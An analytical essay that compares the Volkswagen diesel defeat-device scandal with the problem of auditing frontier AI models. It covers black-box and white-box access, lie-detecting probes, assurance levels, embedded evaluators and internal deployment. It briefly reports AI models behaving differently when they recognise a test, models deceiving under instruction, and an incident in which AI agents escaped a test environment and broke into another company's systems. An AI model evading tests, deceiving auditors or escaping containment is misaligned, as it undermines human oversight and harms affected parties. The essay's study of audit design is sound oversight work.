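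The larger warning came in October 1998, when seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled with the US government. Their software adjusted the fuel injection to save fuel during steady motorway driving, which the laboratory test hardly covered. This raised NOx emissions to as much as three times the limit. About 1.3 million engines had such software. The companies paid $83.4 million in civil penalties, and the government put the total cost of the settlements at about $1 billion.

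The settlements led to road tests of trucks, for which engineers at West Virginia University developed portable measuring equipment. By 2011, heavy diesel engines had to undergo real-world tests as well as laboratory ones (Music 2011, *Comparison of a Work-Based Window Method to NTE Method*). Manufacturers ran some of these road tests themselves. The EPA published the results in its *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* after removing confidential business information.

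Passenger cars had no equivalent road test. Few Americans bought diesel cars, which probably made them seem a low priority. The government had learnt in 1998 that manufacturers could use engine software to exploit the difference between laboratory and road conditions, but for 17 years it used that knowledge mainly to regulate trucks.

### The West Virginia road tests

The same university exposed Volkswagen. In November 2012 Horiba, which makes measuring equipment, told the university's engineers that the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted someone to test diesel cars on American roads. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall that they proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000. CARB let them use its laboratory in El Monte. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, serendipity "played a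 major role".

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how engineers tested three cars on the road. They checked each car for fault codes, found none, and fitted portable instruments. They then drove the cars on five Californian routes: a motorway, a hilly road to Mount Baldy, and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. CARB's laboratory tested two of the cars on rollers.

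The report identified the cars only by letters. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two worst were Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat. The third was a BMW X5. The table's road figures in grams are the limit multiplied by the reported multiples.

| Car | Treatment | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit | NOx on the road, g/km | NOx on the city cycle on rollers, g/km |
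|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetta | NOx trap | 15 to 35 | 0.65 to 1.5 | 0.022 |
| Passat | Urea | 5 to 20 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.016 |
| BMW X5 | Urea | At or below the limit, but about 10 on the hilly route | Up to about 0.4 | Not tested |

The Jetta emitted about half the permitted amount on the rollers, but at least 30 times as much on the road as on the rollers. The engineers started the road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions because exhaust treatment works worst when cold. A broken catalyst could not explain the difference either, because the car would then have failed on the rollers too.

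The Passat averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre on the long trip, six times the limit. But it stayed below the limit on flat stretches with cruise control set at about 120 kilometres an hour, so its equipment could evidently clean the exhaust outside a laboratory. The BMW showed that a diesel could meet the limit in most kinds of driving.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and warned against generalising from three cars. In October 2014 the ICCT combined their results with European ones, covering 15 diesel cars, 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres in total (ICCT 2014). High emissions on the road were common in Europe, where many manufacturers had tuned their cars to a very gentle test. The following year the ICCT distinguished between exploiting such loopholes and using an illegal device, as Volkswagen had done (ICCT 2015).

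### From the road tests to the admission

Some Volkswagen employees learnt of the results in March 2014, two months before the report came out. According to the statement of facts, supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. In April an internal presentation set out what the company might have to pay for each car if regulators found the device.

CARB, in coordination with the EPA, ran more tests and asked increasingly detailed questions. In October 2014 Volkswagen's employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. The company offered repairs and released the 2014 software update during the inquiry. The update included the steering-wheel check, which could make the defeat device more effective in cars that customers brought in for an improvement.

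CARB and the EPA then threatened not to certify the 2016 models, which would have stopped Volkswagen from selling them. On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script that continued the concealment, for use at a meeting with CARB. The next day an employee departed from the script and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to a defeat device on 3 September, almost sixteen months after the university's report. The EPA announced the violation on 18 September. Meanwhile, employees in Germany had been deleting documents.

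Audi held out longer. In March 2015 its employees told CARB that the 3.0-litre cars did not have the same problem, and CARB approved the 2016 models the next day. In November, after the EPA had accused the company, Audi admitted to three undeclared devices and conceded that one was a defeat device. It did not concede until July 2016 that parts of two others were also defeat devices. The law required Audi to declare every such device, but regulators were still getting an incomplete list after the scandal had been widely reported.

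### Searching the engine software

Outsiders began reading the code soon after the announcement. Boing Boing's *Dieselgate* (2015) reports that Daniel Lange and Felix Domke bought Volkswagen engine controllers on eBay, extracted the software and presented their analysis at a hackers' conference that December.

Domke then joined Contag and colleagues in a much larger search. They collected compiled programs from a Volkswagen website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify engines for more power. The enthusiasts also traded Bosch's internal documents, which the researchers used to learn what each part of a program did.

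The tool CurveDiff analysed the programs without running them. Controllers use a standard routine to read a value off a stored curve. CurveDiff looked for places where a program called this routine twice with the same time but different curves, then checked whether a third value lay between the two results. Code that compares a drive with a driving cycle follows this pattern. The tool then compared the stored curves with the published cycles to identify which tests the program was written to detect.

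The tool finished analysing 924 of 963 programs and found a potential defeat device in 406, or 44 percent. In 333 of these, at least one stored cycle was active. The tool also confirmed that the device affected exhaust recirculation in 247 programs. A typical analysis took less than two minutes, at least a hundred times faster than a test on rollers. The researchers used the Volkswagen programs they could find, so the 44 percent is not an estimate for all diesel cars.

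CurveDiff recognises only devices that compare distance with time, as Volkswagen's did. The researchers found a simpler method by manually reading the documents and code for a Fiat 500X. The program cleared the car's NOx trap less often once the engine had been running for 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes), which is about as long as a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, a week before a German environmental group alleged that the car's emissions were excessive. The timer relies on tests being short and does not, strictly speaking, detect them.

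The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch had written both devices and that the carmakers had switched them on and chosen the settings. Buying a component from a supplier therefore did not make the software more trustworthy. In 2019 Bosch accepted a €90 million fine in Germany for failing to supervise its staff properly.

### Copyright and car software

In the United States, research of this kind could be illegal. Section 1201 of the copyright code, which Congress passed in 1998, prohibits bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work, and carmakers lock their software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in 2015, the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked for exemptions so that people could repair cars and look for security flaws in them.

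Carmakers opposed the request, citing safety and pollution. The EPA also opposed it, in a letter of July 2015, because it feared that owners would change the software to get more power and increase emissions as a result. Two months later, the EPA announced Volkswagen's violation. That October, the Librarian of Congress granted exemptions for repair and good-faith security research, but delayed them for a year.

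The EPA's concern about tampering was reasonable. In 2020 the agency estimated that owners had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about a decade. But the Clean Air Act already prohibited tampering, and researchers can read a car's software without modifying the car. The enthusiasts the EPA worried about also supplied much of the material that let Contag and colleagues prove what the software did.

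Outsiders might have caught Volkswagen years earlier, as supporters of the exemptions argued, but there is little evidence for this. Lange and Domke worked in Germany with cheap second-hand parts, and their analysis took only about three months once they knew there was something to find. Nobody in Germany or elsewhere had published such an analysis before the scandal. The lack of a reason to look may have mattered more than the legal risk.

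### Road tests and fuller filings

A week after its announcement, the EPA wrote to all carmakers. Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports that the agency was adding tests to look for defeat devices. Christopher Grundler, who ran its transport office, said the companies "don't need to know" what the new tests were and would not tell them.

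In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of installing at least eight undeclared devices in about 104,000 Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups, and credited the expanded testing programme with revealing the excess NOx. The West Virginia engineers also tested five of these vehicles on rollers and on the road (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*). Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2022 and agreed to pay about $300 million.

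The EU made road tests part of the approval of new models from September 2017. A driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes while portable equipment measures its emissions. Traffic, weather and route differ each time, so software cannot recognise the test by matching the trip to a stored curve. But the rules count only driving within certain ranges of temperature, altitude and style, and a manufacturer can tune a car to pollute more outside those ranges. At first, the rules also let a car emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. The EU later reduced this to 1.43 times, justifying the remaining allowance by the inaccuracy of the portable equipment.

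In 2016 the EU also began to require an "extended documentation package". The manufacturer must explain how its emission controls normally work, list every strategy that changes them in particular conditions, justify each one and estimate its effect on emissions. The main document can be up to 100 pages long, plus annexes. The package is strictly confidential. The approval authority can let the manufacturer keep it, but must first mark and date the version it reviewed.

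This rule gives European authorities roughly the list that American authorities already had when Volkswagen deceived them, so it will not catch a company that is prepared to lie. It is more useful against companies that reduce exhaust treatment in mild or cold weather and claim that this protects the engine, a practice that was common in Europe. An official with the package can at least ask why an engine needs protection at 12°C. The rule also makes lying riskier, because a company would struggle to explain a device missing from a mandatory list as a disagreement over the law.

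Since September 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars already on the market and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Before then, the national authority that had approved a car was often the only body that could rule that the approval was a mistake.

### Penalties and the Cummins settlement

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. An independent monitor oversaw the company, which also had to offer to buy back or repair the American cars. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a Norwegian report of July 2026, puts Volkswagen's fines and compensation worldwide at more than €32 billion, for 11 million cars. American courts imprisoned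 two of its employees, and in May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

Penalties on this scale may not have deterred everyone. Cummins, one of the seven companies in the 1998 settlements, supplied diesel engines for Ram 2500 and 3500 pickups. The US government alleged that about 630,000 trucks from model years 2013 to 2019 had defeat devices, and that about 330,000 from 2019 to 2023 had undeclared devices. In 2024 Cummins agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.675 billion, the largest ever under the Clean Air Act. Recalls and other measures brought the settlement's total cost above $2 billion. Cummins did not admit wrongdoing and said it had seen no evidence of bad faith.

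Most of these trucks went on sale before the full cost to Volkswagen was known, so the case is only weak evidence against deterrence. Cummins says that the EPA and CARB raised concerns while discussing certification of the 2019 trucks, and that it then began a formal review. Officials had learned from more than a year of hearing Volkswagen's excuses what to ask before issuing a certificate.

### What counts as a defeat device

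In December 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software which improves emission controls during approval tests is a defeat device, even if the controls sometimes work equally well on the road, and that a company cannot justify it merely by citing engine wear. In July 2022 the court ruled that Volkswagen cars whose exhaust recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33°C also had a defeat device, and that the exception for protecting the engine could not cover a device that operated for most of the year.

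An English court has since defined defeat devices more narrowly. About 1.6 million claimants sued carmakers in London, and the first trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. According to the barristers' chambers One Essex Court, the claimants alleged about 40 types of defeat device. On 10 July 2026 Judge Sara Cockerill rejected most of the allegations. According to Fountain Court's *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx Emissions litigation* (2026), she ruled that a device is a defeat device only if it detects an official test and its purpose is to make the emission controls work better during that test.

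The claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), report that the judge found unlawful devices in three vehicles, one from Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën. She did not accept that the Mercedes device had made the emission controls less effective, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). She refused permission to appeal on 8 October, so the claimants must ask the Court of Appeal directly (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Mercedes has told a London court that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

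The European definition of a defeat device, as *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) quotes it, covers any element that senses "temperature, vehicle speed, engine speed" or another parameter and reduces the effectiveness of emission controls in normal use. It does not mention tests, so on the wording alone it seems to cover more than software that detects a test. Carmakers argue that every engine has to adapt to conditions and that this is different from cheating. They have a point, since a very broad definition would make ordinary engine settings suspect.

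The narrower reading also makes secrecy more important, because the regulator must then show that the software senses a test, which requires the code, the documents or a witness. Road measurements can provide much of the evidence when the regulator only has to show that emission controls work less well in normal driving. In a 2025 talk, Domke and Burger described reverse-engineering the software of dozens of engine controllers and the difficulty of documenting the results in expert reports that stand up in court.

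The carmakers in the English case filed court documents with the values that control their exhaust systems blacked out. Duane Morris' *English Court Gives Green Light for Public to Access Unredacted Pleadings* reports that before the trial another judge, Mr Justice Constable, opened the unredacted documents to the public because he found "no proper justification" for the secrecy. The cars met standards that had long been out of date for newer models, so the values were probably of little use to a competitor.

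### Secret code or a predictable test?

Volkswagen's six years of escaping detection are better explained by everybody knowing the test than by outsiders being unable to read the code. The West Virginia engineers read no code. On a budget of about $69,000, they drove the cars outside the test conditions that the software was written to detect, and measured far higher emissions than in the laboratory. The Cadillacs, the trucks of the 1990s and the Fiat Chrysler pickups also passed a test that their makers could predict.

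The law already required Volkswagen to describe every device to the EPA, which would have kept the description from competitors. Volkswagen left out the defeat device because the EPA would not have issued a certificate had it known about the device. Trade secrecy in the strict sense therefore had little to do with the omission, and stronger promises of confidentiality would not have led Volkswagen to disclose the device.

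Making tests unpredictable is difficult, however. The Fiat timer would work against any test shorter than 27 minutes, whatever the speeds, and the steering-wheel check would work against any test on rollers. An inspector has to vary everything that a product might use to tell a test from ordinary use. The same problem arises with AI models that behave differently when they are tested. But a legal limit needs a test with repeatable results. The EPA sensibly keeps the published cycle for the limit and uses secret tests to look for cheating, because a suspicious result in a secret test only has to justify further questions.

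The secrecy of the code explains much of the delay after May 2014. Road tests showed that the cars polluted too much but not why, and for almost sixteen months Volkswagen kept offering innocent explanations. An expert who could read the program would have quickly shown that these were false. Kirill Levchenko, one of Contag's co-authors, told UC San Diego that "dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore".

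Officials might have missed a defeat device even if they had read all the code before sale. The Bosch document that describes one version of Volkswagen's device is 8,771 pages long, and the relevant diagram labels the device as an acoustic function for a particular customer. The Fiat's document is even longer, but a patient reader might have caught that device because the document openly names separate logic for "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". CurveDiff could search a program in two minutes, but only because its developers already knew how Volkswagen's device worked. They had a reason to study it because somebody had driven the cars on a road.

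## How much access an AI auditor needs

The West Virginia engineers could drive a Volkswagen on the road without Volkswagen's permission. Most frontier AI models stay on the developer's own servers and customers buy only the answers, so an auditor who wants to see more has to ask. The usual vocabulary for such requests comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They took three terms from software testing and added a fourth:

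- With black-box access, the auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs.
- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees part of what happens inside, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
- With white-box access, the auditor has the whole model. This includes the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model calculates as it processes an input. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further.
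- With outside-the-box access, the auditor sees what surrounds the model: source code, training data, documents, the company's own test results and details of how it uses the model.

| Access | Claims an auditor can check | Claims that stay open | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model refuses these requests, or gets this score on this test | The model never does something | Behaviour that a rival could imitate |
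| White-box | A little further training does not bring back a harmful ability | What the company trained it on, and what the company knew | The weights and the model's design |
| Outside-the-box | The company ran the tests it reports and acted on the results | How the model behaves in situations the company never tested | Training data, methods and failed experiments |

An auditor who can only question a model may find a harmful answer, but can't rule one out, however many harmless answers the model gives. Such black-box tests also combine the model with the filters around it, so the auditor may not know whether the model refused a request or a separate program blocked the reply. A developer who knows the questions beforehand can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

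With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad output. This is faster than guessing, and it finds failures caused by inputs that a person would be unlikely to try. Fine-tuning can show whether a model has dangerous abilities, even if it refuses to use them in every other test. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid this training with a small number of new examples. A hidden ability therefore matters if somebody steals the weights or the company lets customers fine-tune the model.

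Some claims are about the company rather than its model, and an auditor could not learn from the weights whether managers ignored a bad test result. Access to training data has also exposed problems directly, as when researchers searched widely used datasets and found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

A company could give an auditor full access to one model and run another for its customers, so all of these arrangements still need a check that the two models are the same.

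### Weights and source code

If a slot machine withholds royal flushes, a reviewer can find the source code responsible. A model's weights contain no such code because training produced them, and a medium-sized language model has about 70 billion weights. Neither an auditor nor the developer can look up the passage that makes the model lie.

So the auditor experiments on the weights instead of reading them. One common tool is a probe, a small program trained to predict something from the model's activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model flatters its users' political views. The auditor could compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but finding no difference on a hundred questions would be weak evidence about its answers to other questions. If no probe could predict the user's politics from the activations, that would be stronger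 evidence against flattery, because the model would seem to lack the information it needs to flatter them.

A probe may also fail because the probe itself is flawed. Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that these methods were imperfect and that nobody knew how to analyse a large model thoroughly. White-box access therefore lets an AI auditor run better experiments, but it gives the auditor much less understanding than a reviewer gets from source code.

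### An exchange rate between access, data and computing power

In their work on AI lawsuits, Cen and colleagues wanted judges to let a company substitute one kind of access for another. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how well such substitutes work for three audit tasks. They cite an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

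In the new study, a probe stands in for the auditor. The researchers varied three resources: how much of the model's internals the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and its size, which represented computing power. For each combination, they trained the probe on cases with known answers and scored it on new ones, repeating the process 64 times. If two combinations score equally well, an auditor can in principle substitute one for the other.

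| Task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect a false answer from the developer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to one internal layer |

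The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the average error in estimates of the gap by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as one would expect, because an auditor can measure the gap from the model's outputs.

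The second task assumes a dishonest developer. The auditor submits an input, and the developer returns the model's answer to a different input. The researchers scored the probe by how often it ranked a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. Adding the model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added 0.06 and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. With all of this access, the probe scored about 0.69, which is still poor. But inventing intermediate numbers that fit the auditor's input is much harder for a developer than changing a yes to a no.

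For the third task, the researchers used existing transcripts in which a language model judged whether a statement was true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions. The scale is the same as before, and the first figure in this table is calculated from the gain the study reports.

| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
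|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A hundred transcripts with one layer were slightly more useful than 3,000 without it. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, and a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. The number of transcripts needed to replace layer access depends on the model. With Mistral's model, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. From the reply text alone, the score ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma.

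The most important result for auditors is that the probes did much worse on types of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, they scored 0.99 on the type they were trained on but only 0.67 on others. They did no better than guessing on one type, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one. More data often slightly lowered scores on unfamiliar types, and more access sometimes did too, probably because the probes had learnt the peculiarities of one type of lie.

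"Exchange rate" therefore suggests more stability than the study found. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, and all the language-model transcripts came from one benchmark. The study's charts also show the best of 64 runs, so an auditor with one attempt would usually do worse. Someone also needs full access to a model to work out how much access its auditor could do without. The study did not test access to the weights themselves, training data or documents, although Goyal and colleagues say their method could include them.

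Still, the results are useful in negotiations. A developer that refuses to hand over weights could offer the activations from one layer, which for some purposes may give an auditor most of the benefit of having the weights. For a fairness audit, it could allow more queries. But no number of queries will make up for missing access if the auditor worries that the developer is falsifying the answers.

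### What a leak would cost

Developers have better reasons for secrecy than most of the companies in the earlier cases. Stolen weights are ready to run, they come without the safeguards the developer put around the model, and no court order will get the copies back.

Even black-box access reveals something useful to a rival, who can train a model on the answers, a method called distillation. The copy has different weights and may well be worse, but the rival has avoided much of the work of finding out how to produce such answers. Queries can also reveal particular secrets. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used ordinary queries to recover part of a commercial language model's weights, and in 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues extracted books that commercial models had memorised.

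The risk that an auditor could use its queries to copy a model is a weak argument for refusing black-box access to a model already on sale, because any customer can send the same queries. An auditor also needs relatively few queries. The largest audit in the study by Goyal and colleagues used 3,000 transcripts, probably far too few to copy a frontier model. The argument is stronger for unreleased models and for versions without safeguards, which customers cannot query.

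### Supervised access

The reply to these worries is that auditors can work with a company's secrets without taking them away. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors send their programs to the developer's servers, run them on the real model and receive only the results. The auditors could first develop their tests on a mock model and mock data. For work that needs more freedom, they could use a secure room at the company, much like the reviewers of Huawei's code in Banbury. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities.

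Access can also come in stages. An auditor might start with queries, and get access to activations or fine-tuning only if the first results raise a question that the auditor can't answer with queries.

Even if the weights stay on the server, some results would let an auditor reconstruct them. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to object to particular requests, with somebody to decide the dispute. Someone who reads a trading program can remember its main idea, but nobody will memorise 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes in a common format. An auditor can easily remember training methods and failed experiments, so outside-the-box access may be harder to protect than white-box access, although it sounds more modest. Developers already run this risk with their own staff, whom competitors regularly recruit.

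Too much company supervision of auditors can also undermine an audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want test environments where the company cannot watch the auditor's tests, since it might otherwise train its models to pass them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that one precaution under discussion was to have company employees observe outside evaluators as they work. Employees can check what evaluators take out of the building with little harm to the audit, but reading the evaluators' questions might make the test unreliable.

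### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. Many of its 48 authors come from organisations that evaluate AI models and would presumably get some of the auditing work. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can miss |
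|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, plus output probabilities and the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Differences between policy and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; records of computer use; interviews with staff | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
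| 3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model; training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

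Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. When they wrote, auditors had run a few level 1 pilots. They thought level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

Volkswagen might well have passed an audit at the first or second level, because both assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. These levels are more useful against carelessness, and against a company that reports only its better test results. Stating the assumption is an improvement on a plain certificate, which readers may mistake for a guarantee against fraud.

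The audits cover the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one model can mislead. The company may run a riskier version elsewhere, or change a filter the week after the audit. If it protects its public service well but stores the model's weights carelessly, someone who steals them can bypass the safeguards that the auditor tested.

Much of the scheme comes from other industries. Financial auditors already distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance, and between error and fraud. The idea of testing at several stages comes from food safety, and the practice of having testers behave like attackers comes from computer security. The habit of studying a whole system comes from aviation. Brundage and colleagues also draw a warning from that industry, blaming the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on letting the manufacturer certify too much of its own work. The top level draws on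 the verification of arms-control treaties.

Philanthropists and AI companies now pay for most of this work. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the findings, and at level 3 they require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large customers or an industry levy might provide it. They recommend none of these because there is little evidence on which works best. Elsewhere, rules often treat an auditor as too dependent if one client provides 10 or 15 percent of its fees. That standard is hard to apply when there are so few frontier companies.

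### Permanent supervisors

Private auditors can report a problem, but they can't stop a company from releasing a model. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a 2025 paper by Peter Wills, argues for a government supervisor that assigns a permanent team to each frontier developer, as bank supervisors do with the largest banks. The team could demand almost any document, question staff and attend meetings. It could also delay a release, order changes or have a model withdrawn.

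Supporters of a permanent audit team argue that companies learn to satisfy any fixed inspection, and that AI changes too quickly for an annual one. A permanent team also gets to know one company's people and systems. It would mostly check how the company manages risk, and repeat a safety test itself if the result looked odd. It would seldom need the training algorithms, which are among the most valuable secrets. It would have to be in the company's offices only when it worked on the weights, which should stay there.

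The cost seems manageable because so few companies are at the frontier. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank groups. The same staffing for five AI companies would take 75 to 100 people. But there is no accepted measure of how safe a model is. Bank examiners have agreed measures of risk, although these worked badly at JPMorgan in 2012.

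The companies have so far offered a voluntary, private version. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers promised to host "embedded" evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes this as giving outsiders employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least quarterly. It would start with how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models' aims match their developers' intentions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the promises may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

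OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

OpenAI had granted much less access earlier in the year, after its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

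### Who chooses the auditor, and who is qualified

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator who embarrasses one of them may not get access to its next model. This puts pressure on evaluators even if nobody threatens them. A written promise of independence helps only if the evaluator can risk losing access by using it.

The two companies' chief executives have publicly supported evaluators' freedom to publish. In private, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators published because the findings might reveal trade secrets. Another person familiar with such dealings said that information a company considers crucial property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. The company has a legitimate interest in such cases but a weak claim to decide them alone.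 The European Medicines Agency lets a drug company propose redactions and then decides which to accept, and a neutral body could do the same for AI.

More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. It demands that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. It also says that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that each company should use several evaluators with differing views.

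Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the forum's own members are independent. He points to staff who move between these groups and AI companies, and to shared funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI catastrophes. Rajiv Dattani, a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, for instance, is on the board of the evaluator METR and used to advise another, Transluce. These ties don't show that anyone has softened a finding, and donors who fear AI may make evaluators harsher. But the objection weakens the letter's demand for several evaluators, because organisations with the same background and donors may overlook the same things.

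The small number of experts makes these problems harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. A government that wanted 100 supervisors would have to hire many of them from these groups or from the companies it meant to supervise. Long waiting periods between jobs, a normal protection against regulatory capture, would reduce the supply further. A rule that Reuters says was under discussion would also reduce it, by stopping an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as auditors and letting recent AI company employees do narrow technical tasks but not lead audits.

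The science of AI evaluation is also young. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the field's methods and its independence. Even an evaluator with full access and no conflicts of interest would still have to decide what to measure.

### Models that never leave the company

Developers use some of their most capable models only internally, often for months before releasing anything. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain that these models may have fewer safeguards than the public versions and much wider permissions. An internal model might be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Companies also use versions that comply with any request, because these are more useful for research.

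When a company sells a model, a regulator can learn about it from customer complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage. A regulator has none of these sources for an internal model, and might have a legal right to demand the weights without knowing that the model exists. An internal model also keeps changing, since the company doesn't have to keep it stable for customers, so an audit can be out of date within days.

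Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument holds for any harm that occurs before release.

A resident evaluator might hear of an internal model from the staff who use it. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to account for how the company uses its computing power. Training a large model takes a lot of it, so a company that can't explain what its computers were doing for a month may have an undeclared model. This accounting is technically difficult, and at the lower assurance levels an auditor would probably have to accept the company's own figures.

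## What AI laws and government testing programmes let inspectors see

The European Union can demand a frontier developer's documents, test its models and fine it for refusing. California requires developers to publish some documents and report certain dangers to the state, but doesn't give officials the right to test models. The US federal government tests models under agreements that companies are formally free to decline.

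| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must file | Technical documents on request; reports of serious incidents | Reports of serious incidents; summaries of the risks from internal models | Nothing, because taking part is voluntary |
| What it may black out | Nothing in what it sends to the regulator | Trade secrets and security details in what it publishes | Unknown, because the rules are unpublished |
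| Who may see the full text | The AI Office and experts it appoints | No official automatically | Officials from several agencies, according to press reports |
| Who may test the model | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Nobody under this law | The government, for up to 30 days |
| What refusal costs | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | No stated penalty |

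### Documents and tests under the AI Act

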